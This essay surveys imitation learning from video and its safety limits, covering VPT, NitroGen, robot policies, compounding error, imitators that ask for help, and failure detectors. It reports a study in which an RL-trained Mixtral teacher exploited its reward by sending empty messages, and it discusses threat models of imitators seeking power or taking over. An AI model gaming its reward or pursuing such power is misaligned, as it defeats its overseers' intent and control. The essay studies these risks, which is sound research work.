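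Further training on narrower data brought large gains. After training on 420 hours of people building simple houses, with true action labels, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and went on to make stone tools. That works out to about 40 tables an hour, over seven times what the paid players made in ordinary play. The policy may have made so many because each house-building recording started in a new world, where a table is one of the first things to make, and ended within 20 minutes, while the test lasted an hour. The policy also had little memory, receiving only 6.4 seconds of past frames according to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024).

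Reinforcement learning then let the policy practice in the states it reached itself. After training on videos of the early game and then playing about 1.3 million practice games, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute games and a diamond one in 2.5%. Human players who set out to make a diamond pickaxe made the iron one in 57% of games and the diamond one in 12%. The same practice without video training achieved almost nothing, so the policy needed the videos to learn useful habits and the practice to make them more reliable.

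### A thousand games and eleven million hours

NitroGen (2026) extends the approach from one game to more than 1,000. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of video with controller displays from 818 creators and trained on 40,000 of those hours. The idling problem came up again, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half of the time. They also covered up the controller display so the policy couldn't learn to read the player's inputs from it.

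Without extra training, the policy completed a substantial share of 30 tasks in ten games. Some of the games have fixed levels, which the policy might have memorized, and others generate a new level for every attempt. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of game, which is good evidence that the policy doesn't depend on having seen the exact scene.

To test learning on a new game, they left one game out of the training data, trained the policy further on a limited amount of play from it, and compared the result with a network trained only on that play. In a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of data, earlier training on other games raised success by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and 5% on tasks particular to that game. These are relative gains, so a 52% gain would turn a success rate of 40% into about 61%. Combat and navigation work similarly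 in many games, whereas the rules of a particular game have to be learned from that game. The experiment measures how much training on video helps a policy learn a new game, not how well the policy plays one without further training.

Standard Intelligence trained its inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of labeled screen recordings, about 20 times as much as VPT used, and then used the model to label 11 million hours of video. The resulting policy, FDM-1, can use up to an hour and 40 minutes of past video, compared with VPT's few seconds.

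The company also compared policies trained on the larger collection, with inferred labels, to policies trained on the paid recordings, with true labels. The policies trained on inferred labels did better at mouse tasks. They also improved at typing and verbal tasks, but more slowly, which Standard Intelligence attributes to noise in the labels. That would make sense if small errors matter less in mouse tasks than in typing, since a cursor that lands two pixels away can still hit the button, while any wrong letter is a typo.

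FDM-1 also drove a real car around a block in San Francisco after training on less than an hour of driving data. Before that training, it predicted the correct choice among left, right and no action 50% of the time, significantly better than a version not trained on internet video. Standard Intelligence doesn't report how often a person had to step in, so the drive is evidence that FDM-1 learns quickly in a new setting, but little evidence of how the policy behaves after a mistake.

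### Robots trained on first-person video

Kareer and colleagues tested human video more directly by filming people doing things their robots had never done. They started with a policy that already had extensive robot training, then trained it further on equal parts robot data from a similar task and first-person human video of the new one.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Hours of human video | Robot data only | With human video |
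|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | A new kitchen | 3 | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | A new home | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects | 3 | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs | Sorting by color | 5 | 57% | 78% |

A few hours of human video therefore helped a robot handle places, objects and a task that were missing from its own data. Without the video, the robot put eggs into the two cartons more or less at random. It could already pick up an egg, so it mainly learned from the video where each egg should go.

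The benefit appeared only once the earlier robot training covered enough scenes, tasks and types of robot. At that point, the network's internal representations of human and robot data also overlapped more. The demonstrators repeated each task in separate takes and kept their hands in view, so the results don't show what ordinary home video would achieve.

In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues assembled 1,362 hours of first-person video from 2,087 people and ran the same experiments in several laboratories, with three kinds of robot. Adding human data improved the robots' performance, but adding more kept helping only if the training data included human and robot recordings of the same tasks in similar scenes.

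### Does breadth cure the problem?

Enough video could plausibly solve the coverage problem. Over millions of hours, people drop things, take wrong turns and click the wrong button, and then usually correct their mistakes. A crowd of beginners provides far more of these mistakes and corrections than a careful demonstrator like ALVINN's driver.

The bound that Spencer and colleagues derived depends on what the footage shows as well as how much there is. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrators do, its loss is at most TCuε. When a policy spends 10% of its time in states that make up 0.1% of the footage, C is at least 100. Ten times as much video of the same kind may reduce ε, but it doesn't change C. If the new video instead shows enough slips and recoveries that those states make up 1% of the footage, C can fall to 10.

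Some experiments support collecting broader video data. VPT's policies started making crafting tables only with more than 5,000 hours of video. In *EgoVerse*, filming in more places mattered most for success in new environments, especially when data was limited, while filming more people made the policy more robust to people it had not seen. These results show that breadth reduces the mismatch that exists before a policy acts, but not how much it helps once the policy starts acting.

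Studies of recovery data have used sources other than internet video. DART's deliberately disturbed demonstrations and DreamVLA's corrections both worked better than similar amounts of ordinary demonstration data, but both sets of recoveries were collected for the kinds of mistakes the learner itself makes. Nobody appears to have compared a policy trained on a full set of internet videos with one trained on an equally large set without the slips and recoveries.

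Human recoveries probably also cover machine mistakes poorly. People rarely stand motionless in Minecraft for most of an hour, so few videos show how to get out of that state. A person who misses a cup feels the miss and corrects it within a fraction of a second. A robot may instead close its gripper on air and move the empty gripper to the table, as the marshmallow robot did, and the most similar human footage shows a hand carrying a cup.

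Selection removes some of the recoveries that do happen. Creators cut out failed attempts and the long walk back after getting lost. At such a cut, an inverse dynamics model compares two frames that no single action connects, and it may infer an action that nobody took. Controller displays first became common among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, although many casual players now use them too. Researchers then filter the video again. NitroGen discarded 45% of its raw footage to keep the policy from idling, but the same rule would also remove footage of a player pausing to work out what went wrong. *EgoVerse*'s industry partners likewise kept only segments dense with hand activity.

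The people in a video also can't supply corrections. The breadth of video data probably makes the policy less likely to leave familiar states in the first place and gives it more ways to recover from mistakes that people also make. For mistakes that only a machine makes, video helps only if the policy can generalize from footage of something else.

### Drift inside a learned video simulator

A learned video simulator might offer a way around the missing demonstrator. It predicts the next frames from the past frames and an action, so a policy can act in it without a real robot. *mimic-video*, by Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, mentions earlier work that uses such simulators to test policies and to train them in the style of DAgger.

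The simulator has the same weakness as a clone. It learns from real frames, but when it runs for more than one step, it has to continue from frames it generated. If each step also amplifies the existing error, the total error grows exponentially, as with the broom balanced on a palm. At 20 frames per second, a simulator takes 50 steps in two and a half seconds. A policy inside the simulator then reacts to the false frames, which makes its next action less suitable and the following frame harder to predict.

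The simulator's predictions are likely to be least accurate when the policy makes a mistake, which is when they matter most. A simulator trained mostly on successful grasps may show a cup rising with a gripper that missed it. Testing the policy in that simulator would count the miss as a success, and training it there would reward the miss. Keeping simulated runs short and restarting them from real images limits these errors, but short runs can't reveal a failure that takes ten minutes to develop.

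Pai and colleagues measured how much prediction errors reduce the success of a robot that acts on a predicted video of its task. When they supplied internal features of the true future video instead of the predicted one, success was nearly perfect, so the robot had little trouble translating a correct picture of the future into movements. Success was lower with predictions, though it improved after the video model had trained on footage of the robot.

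Requiring a simulator to match reality perfectly is too strict, because even a real game can fail to reproduce its own earlier run. Magne and colleagues recorded people playing for five minutes in parts of games without deliberate randomness, then replayed the same inputs from the same starting point. The replays visibly diverged after about one minute in games with continuous controls and three minutes in games with only buttons. Since a policy can respond to the small differences that build up, while recorded inputs can't, the useful test of a simulator is whether policies succeed and fail in it about as often, and in the same ways, as they do in the real world.

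## What it means for an imitator to stay within human bounds

The claim that a policy trained on human behavior stays within human bounds can mean at least four things:

- Human-like actions: each action is one that a person might take in that situation.
- Human-like runs: whole courses of action occur about as often as they do among people.
- Human-level ability: the policy can't do anything that people can't do.
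- Human-level harm: the policy does no worse damage than people would in its place, and does it no more often.

A policy can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Human actions that add up to something else

Suppose a policy trained on recordings of bookkeepers has access to a company's accounts and pays a $900 invoice at every step. On a typical screen, a bookkeeper pays one about 1% of the time, so each payment is something a person might do. After 1,000 steps, though, the policy has paid out $900,000. If a bookkeeper's choices at each step were independent, the chance of making all 1,000 payments would be $10^{-2000}$.

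Human-like actions would guarantee human-like runs under a stricter definition, in which the policy gives each action the same probability that people would, given everything that has happened so far. Multiplying those probabilities along a run would then give the human probability of the whole run. But a policy that sees only the current screen may pay an invoice twice, because nothing in its input shows that it has already paid.

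A policy can also exceed human ability while taking only human-like actions. Suppose that in each of 40 chess positions, 70% of players find the best move. A policy that always plays the most common move finds all 40, while a typical player would do so less than once in a million games. A policy that is less able than humans can still do more harm. A self-driving car that stops dead on a highway drives worse than almost anyone and is more dangerous.

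The most demanding standard requires a policy's runs to be human-like. A policy that met it exactly would have human ability and cause as much harm as humans do, including through any fraud and recklessness in the data. Real policies only approximate this standard, so we need to know what a close approximation guarantees.

### Close on average, but not on rare events

Let P be the probability distribution over whole runs when people act, and Q the distribution when the policy acts. For any event E, such as "the car hits a pedestrian",

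$$Q(E) \le P(E) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The bound holds because the total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

A distance of 0.01 allows the policy to change up to 1% of its runs in any way. If people brake hard on 20% of drives, the policy does so on 19% to 21%. But if people cause some disaster once in a billion runs, the policy could cause it in about 1% of runs, which is ten million times as often, and still be within the bound.

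Neither testing nor more data closes this gap easily. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes a disaster less than once in a billion runs, its developers would need about three billion runs without a disaster. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires about 37 billion demonstrations to keep the share of runs that no demonstrator would produce below one in a billion.

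### What log loss leaves open

Behavior cloning doesn't minimize total variation distance. The average log loss of a policy over a run is the sum of two parts. One is the unpredictability of people themselves, which no policy can reduce. The other is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{\text{runs}} P(\text{run}) \log \frac{P(\text{run})}{Q(\text{run})}.$$

If this excess loss is 0.001 nats per step (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), the KL divergence over 1,000 steps is 1 nat.

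To see how much inhuman behavior that permits, suppose the policy spends a share u of its runs on things no person ever does, and otherwise reproduces human runs in the right proportions. Each human run then has probability $(1-u)P$ under the policy, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{\text{runs}} P(\text{run}) \log \frac{1}{1-u} = -\log(1-u).$$

Setting this equal to 1 gives u = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. No other arrangement allows more. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(Q/P) over human runs is at most the logarithm of the average of Q/P, which is log(1 − u). It follows that

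$$u \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

The 63% is a worst case, in which all of the excess loss comes from inhuman behavior. Ordinary misjudgments also add to the excess. A policy that goes left 60% of the time at a fork where people go left half the time has an excess loss of about 0.02 nats there, the same as 20 average steps in this example. Inhuman behavior may also be harmless, like a cursor that moves in perfectly straight lines. The loss alone doesn't show which of these cases applies. It doesn't even show how large the excess is, because nobody knows exactly how unpredictable people are.

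Log loss also penalizes a policy more for missing human behavior than for adding inhuman behavior. If people do something on 1% of runs and the policy does it on one run in a million, the loss rises by about 0.08 nats. If the policy instead spends 1% of its runs on something no person does, the loss rises by only about 0.01 nats. The loss becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something people do, but it stays finite however often the policy behaves inhumanly, as long as every human behavior keeps some probability.

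The reversed divergence, KL(Q‖P), is infinite if the policy ever does something that people never do. But computing it requires knowing how likely people would be to behave as the policy did, and recordings of people don't show this for runs that only the policy produces. The divergence also puts only a weak limit on how often the policy causes events that are rare but possible among people. If it equals 1, a disaster that people cause in one run in a billion can still happen in about 6% of the policy's runs.

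### An imitator that asks for help

To keep rare events rare, a bound must multiply the human probability by a modest factor instead of adding a fixed amount to it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that comes close to this by asking the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. Unlike DAgger, which asks for help during training, this imitator can ask at any time. It also works in a world that never resets, whereas most earlier theory assumed repeated attempts.

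The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model π is a complete policy with a prior weight w(π), and the weights sum to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. Update the weight of each model by Bayes' rule, according to how much probability it gave to the actions the demonstrator has taken so far.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets.
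3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and take the action with that probability:

$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \text{kept}} \pi(a \mid h),$$

where h is everything that has happened so far.

4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, let the demonstrator choose the action.

Suppose an imitator reaches a fork in the road with two models of the demonstrator remaining. One gives left and right 50% each, and the other gives left 40% and right 60%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 50%, and asks with the remaining 10%. If one model gives braking 100% and the other gives accelerating 100%, the lower probability is zero for both actions, and the imitator always asks.

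As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action. The demonstrator also acts at step $t$ with probability $\theta_t$, so the total probability of any action is at most $1 + \theta_t$ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero. Over a whole run, the factors $1 + \theta_t$ multiply to at most $e^{\sum_t \theta_t}$. If the values of $\theta_t$ never add up to more than 2, for example, a disaster that has a one-in-a-billion chance with the demonstrator in charge has at most about a seven-in-a-billion chance when the imitator shares control.

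### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved bounds that don't require any such limit on θ. Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the kept set is at most α/w, so α should be far smaller than w. The requests for help also become rarer over time, because

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le s, \qquad s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big),$$

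where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum runs over an unlimited number of steps, so a finite total means that θ has to shrink toward zero. The imitator may still ask occasionally forever.

For an event B that the demonstrator would cause within t steps with probability P(B), the chance that the imitator causes it while the true model stays in the kept set is at most about

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\big(\log \frac{t^2 s}{27\,P(B)}\big)^3},$$

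leaving out a smaller correction inside the cube. This bound goes to zero as P(B) does, but extremely slowly. Take a favorable case with two possible actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps. The bound then falls below 1 only for events with a probability under about $10^{-21{,}000}$. So the theorem establishes that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it isn't a usable safety figure. Unlike the theorems about average cost, it doesn't need to cap how bad an event can be.

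The imitator did far better than these bounds in a toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and α set to $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit, s, would be about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

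### What the imitator needs

The list of models has to contain the demonstrator's exact policy, the same realizability assumption that Foster and colleagues made. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic for real demonstrators. A designer also has to choose α without knowing w, and their paper offers no general method for doing so. The bound on rare events also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. This assumption would fail if a client were offended to learn that a machine sent the email.

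The demonstrator must also be available while the policy is in use and able to act in time.

The largest obstacle is computation. In the most general version, the list contains every computer program that could describe the demonstrator, with shorter programs given more weight. Restricting the list to fast programs makes the imitator computable in principle, but not practical. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe a practical approximation as an open problem. An obvious candidate is to train several networks and ask for help whenever they disagree. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same plausible model of the demonstrator.

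### Why an ordinary Bayesian imitator allows strange behavior

A more conventional Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models, weighted by plausibility, instead of taking the minimum. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that such an imitator must assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because in a new situation it doesn't know enough to rule them out.

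Suppose every recording of the bookkeeper dates from before 2030. For each model of the bookkeeper, there is another that behaves identically until the date on the screen reaches 2030, then transfers all the money to a single account. Both models make the same predictions on the recordings, so the second has less weight only because its program is longer. If the change in behavior at 2030 adds 100 bits to the program, the second model has $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the first, or about $10^{-30}$. More recordings from before 2030 would not change this ratio.

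A probability of $10^{-30}$ hardly matters if the imitator only samples from its predictions, but it does matter if developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, as they did with VPT, and rely on a penalty for departing from the imitator to keep the policy human-like. The penalty is usually the KL divergence from the new policy to the imitator. Starting the strange behavior adds about 100 bits, or 69 nats, to this penalty, and the policy can then continue the behavior indefinitely with almost no further increase.

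With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the switch needs a longer description. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that the length of the shortest description of an event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

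A policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the person being imitated. Suppose a person never takes some action, and both the imitator and the new policy take it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is about 0.005 nats, and that from the new policy to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the new policy to the person is infinite. Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because even with a perfect copy of the person as the reference, reinforcement learning would shift as much probability as the limit allows to whatever actions score best under a flawed reward.

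The imitator that asks for help avoids this problem. It almost certainly never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of it to play a teacher, with the original Mixtral playing the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. They capped the copy's total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, which is only about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

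The trained teacher learned to send empty messages, because these tended to get empty replies, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The policy used most of its permitted divergence from the original model early on, when it switched to silence. In comparisons of the conversations, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat version 89% of the time and above the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

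An allowance of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the original model does in roughly one of every 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they're right, the original model already overestimated how often this happens, and reinforcement learning exploited the error. The experiment shows that a limit that looks tight per token can allow a complete change in behavior over a conversation. It doesn't show that Mixtral reasons like a Bayesian, and it doesn't test the more worrying claim that the most rewarding strategies tend to be simple, because silence would be simple whatever the reward.

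### Detecting unfamiliar situations in practice

Robotics researchers use simpler methods to decide when a person should step in. Most of these methods score how unusual each moment of a run looks and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained failure detectors on successful runs only, because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. When real robots had to fold a crumpled towel or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new color, detectors with thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged almost every success as a failure.

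A policy may generalize to an unfamiliar situation, so the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its possible next actions are unusually scattered. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a network to reproduce the outputs of a random network on successful runs, then measure its error on new images. Across five tasks, the detector caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successes. When either signal alone could raise an alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

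Those error rates make most alarms false when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, a detector that catches 91% of failures and flags 35% of successes will raise about 45 correct alarms and about 330 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight will be correct.

A policy can fail without doing anything that looks unusual. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a policy's internal features with those from its training data and checks whether successive action chunks agree where they overlap. On six real tasks with two policies, its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. It can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because both the features and the planned actions may look normal. The cloned cars that stopped and never set off again failed in this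 way.

### Detectors meet new tasks too

A detector also learns from data, so it can struggle in unfamiliar situations just like the policy it monitors. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on failed and successful runs, with labels for when each failure became apparent. The table gives the percentage of failures it caught by that moment, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%.

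| Tasks held out of training | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual simulated tasks | 68 | 40 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 67 | 47 |
| Entire skills, such as pushing a button | 68 | 39 |
| Tasks on a real robot | 48 | 26 |

The detector did better than most alternatives on unfamiliar tasks, but on the real robot it was only slightly better than chance.

Statistical guarantees weaken in the same way. Many detectors set their thresholds by *conformal prediction*, which limits the rate of false alarms as long as future runs resemble those used for calibration. It usually sets no limit on missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues used a procedure that calibrates for both kinds of error at once and gives no threshold if the detector can't meet the targets. It gave none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. When it gave a threshold,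 both targets held on familiar tasks every time. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for two common calibration methods.

Even an accurate detector helps only if someone can still intervene successfully. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore recommends testing detectors together with the interventions they trigger. *AutoIntervene* (2026) uses separate thresholds for handing control to a person and for returning it to the policy. On nine real tasks, training on the resulting corrections improved the policy with much less operator time than recording more full demonstrations. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses past interventions to teach a robot when help is likely to be useful. In tests with people, this reduced unnecessary requests and gave novices more support without making experts perform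 worse.

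## Does video imitation stay human-like in new situations?

An imitator that asks for help needs a person on call. A more ambitious hope is that a policy trained on enough human behavior will stay human-like by itself, even in situations that no recording covers. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human behavior, which is what training aims at, is bounded.
2. Training brings the policy close to human behavior in recorded situations.
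3. In use, the policy stays in or near such situations.
4. Where it doesn't, it acts as a person would, because it has learned what produces human behavior.
5. Its behavior therefore stays bounded and human-like.

### Two published cases for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well. They see the danger in long-term planning systems that developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

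Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary. In several, part of the network acquires its own goal and takes over the output. In another, an imitator of human writing comes to treat its output as the origin story of a superintelligent machine, and acts as that machine would. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a character who takes over the world but can't write a plan that would work, so a good imitation of that author couldn't either.

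The paper never discusses distribution shift or compounding error. It comes closest when it remarks that, after training, developers use the network to predict human actions "in arbitrary contexts". Both writers know the problem well. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda warned that if a learner's outputs affect what it sees next, its situation in use could lose all resemblance to training. Their solution was an imitator that asks for help, but the safety case doesn't require one.

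This gap matters less for their conclusion than for the broader claim about human-like behavior. Ruling out extinction only requires that an imitator's failures fall well short of a takeover. A cloned driver that steers into a ditch, for example, has failed to drive like a human but doesn't threaten humanity.

The post *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* argues for video in particular. It proposes that 1,000 volunteers wear cameras 14 hours a day for five years, which would produce about 25 million hours of first-person footage for under $2 million. A model trained on this footage would predict a person's next action from all of that person's earlier recordings.

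The post bases its argument for safety on how much more continuous video records than ordinary text. A published paragraph doesn't show the author's drafts or inner dialogue, so many different mental processes could have produced it. Video shows much more of what led up to each action, so the post argues that a model could predict it well only by using algorithms very similar to those in the human brain, which would also generalize in similar ways. The model's values would then be no worse than those of the people recorded, and its intelligence would be limited to the human level, at least at first.

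The post acknowledges that video doesn't record thoughts, so a model could still find some other way to predict the behavior and then do something undesirable in an unfamiliar situation. It calls this risk "not too great", but gives no experiment or calculation to support that.

### Is human behavior a bounded target?

People are slow, get tired, and can't be duplicated, which limits what they do regardless of their choices. A cloned policy imitates those choices, but its speed and the number of copies depend on the hardware. If a person would forward a false rumor to ten friends, 100,000 faithful clones could send it to a million people, even though each clone does only what the person would have done.

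The same ambiguity affects the observation that no human has ever controlled humanity. Nobody has been able to, so we can't infer much from history about how many people would do it if they could. The observation is good evidence about an imitator with ordinary human powers, but much weaker for one with powers that no recorded person had.

Human-like behavior may also be unsafe. A commenter on the post *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them wouldn't be either. For example, a human driver might panic on ice and brake too hard, and a policy that imitates human drivers might do the same.

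The target also depends on what the network has to predict. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the lifelogging post, points out that predicting internet text is harder than being a person, because the text includes experimental results that no human could have foreseen. Training on video raises the same issue if the network has to predict the frames as well as the actions, since nobody can foresee exactly how a spilled drink will spread. The actions would still come from people, but training would push the network to learn more about the world than any of them knew.

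With these qualifications, the first premise is sound for a single policy that acts at human speed with a person's tools.

### Does the policy stay near its data?

The second premise has the best theoretical support, a theorem by Foster and colleagues, but wrong action labels and missing information weaken the theorem's guarantee for imitation from video.

Compounding error bears on the third premise, but its severity varies. Gao and colleagues advise against blaming supervised learning itself when a cloned policy fails, because the cause may lie in the coverage of the data, the amount of history the policy receives or the number of actions it carries out at once. Whether a policy stays near its data therefore depends on the policy and the task. A stable robot arm trained on varied demonstrations can stay near its data, yet leave it after someone raises the table by ten centimeters.

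Even a favorable answer usually holds only for most runs, and what happens in the rest depends on the fourth premise.

### Does it act as a person would elsewhere?

The theory of cloning does not support the fourth premise for a policy that acts alone. Foster and colleagues' theorem sets no limit on what the policy does after it first departs from the demonstrator. Simchowitz and colleagues describe two systems with identical recordings, showing that the data may not even determine what the demonstrator would have done.

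Any reason to expect imitation to stay human-like in new situations must therefore come from how networks happen to generalize. According to Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued that networks favor simple explanations. If the simplest explanation of a large amount of human behavior is the process that produced it, a network might find that process. But the simplest rule that fits the recordings can also be a shortcut, such as braking whenever the brake light is on. More varied footage rules out more shortcuts, but only those that predict the wrong action somewhere in the footage.

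NitroGen's results on newly generated game levels and the robot that learned egg sorting from human video are encouraging, because both show that a policy can use what it has learned in scenes that were not in its training data. However, a new level usually follows familiar rules, and the human video included egg sorting.

A more direct test is to change something that would make a person act differently. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) changed the weight of simulated containers, making them heavier without changing their shape, as if someone had filled them. One mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. Six robot policies attempted 23 such tasks, in which either the instruction mentioned the contents or the image showed them.

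Most of the policies lifted the heavier objects much as they had lifted the light ones, and their success rates fell. Three moved differently, but in response to the new words or pixels, not the weight. People lift heavier things more slowly, but none of the policies did. The simulator gives every object the same density, so in training the policies had never needed to treat a full mug differently from an empty one. They therefore learned a movement that works for light mugs without learning why a person would change it.

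*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes even less human behavior. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene, a policy still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on empty air. When the bottle was present but they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the policy put it in the basket as usual. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), when the only object present wasn't the one named in the instruction, robots picked it up anyway, often more than 75% of the time. Most people would have pointed out that the requested object was missing.

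These policies learned from robot demonstrations, often finishing training on a narrow set of scenes, so the results may understate how well a model trained on millions of hours of human life would do. But most of them started from large networks already trained on a broad range of images and text. Xu found that robot training made an object's weight harder to read from the networks' internal representation of its name, though slightly easier from their representation of the camera image. Starting with broad knowledge doesn't guarantee that the finished policy acts on it.

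Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle this question, which is to train a policy only on a large collection of human video, put it in situations the footage doesn't cover, and compare its actions with those of people in the same situations.

### Could a clone learn to pursue goals too well?

An imitator might also go wrong by learning to plan much as humans do but without their limits. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, reasons that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn to approximate the planning behind them, but probably not exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, or might want only so much of something. The model might learn the same planning process without that limit, which could give it a reason to seek resources or power even though the person had no such reason.

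Cohen and Hutter restate the objection as the claim that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a network has to predict its entire training set, and that people never act optimally in this extreme sense. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. A model that predicted human behavior in most contexts and perfect optimization in a few would be oddly complicated. Training will also tend to make any small change that helps a model fit human behavior better.

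This reply works when the data include enough decisions in which the human limit matters. Suppose a learner prefers shorter descriptions, and leaving out the limit saves 10 bits. The unlimited planner then starts out 1,024 times as plausible as the human one. If each recorded decision in which the limit matters halves those odds, the two are equally plausible after ten such decisions, and the human version is about 1,000 times as plausible after 20. Decisions in which the limit makes no difference leave the odds unchanged, however many there are.

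The limit on planning affects many everyday decisions. People go to bed with work unfinished, stop earning when they could earn more, and lose interest in games they are winning. The lifelogging data would therefore contain plenty of evidence against an unlimited planner. The objection is stronger for narrow data, such as one-hour recordings of people working hard on a single task, where someone who plans an hour ahead and someone who plans without limit may do exactly the same things.

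Krueger was very uncertain how important the objection was and gave several reasons it might not matter, including that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless. The calculation also assumes a learner that weighs explanations explicitly, which real networks do at best approximately. No experiment seems to have shown a cloned policy planning further ahead than the people it copied. The failures researchers see mostly involve too little planning.

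### Clumsy failures and skillful ones

Anyone who doubts the fourth premise could therefore fall back on the argument that a clone far from its data may be too incompetent to do anything very bad. Seizing power, for instance, takes many skillful steps in a row, and such a clone would struggle even with simple tasks like opening a door.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this kind of failure *capability misgeneralization* and distinguishes it from *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. In its example, a game agent kept skillfully collecting keys in a setting where most of them no longer helped it open boxes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because an agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

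It is reasonable to argue that a cloned policy would be too clumsy to take over once it leaves its human data. But clumsiness is a weak limit on harm in general, because it takes no skill to drive into a crowd or drop a pan of hot oil. The harm a clumsy action can do depends mostly on what the machine controls.

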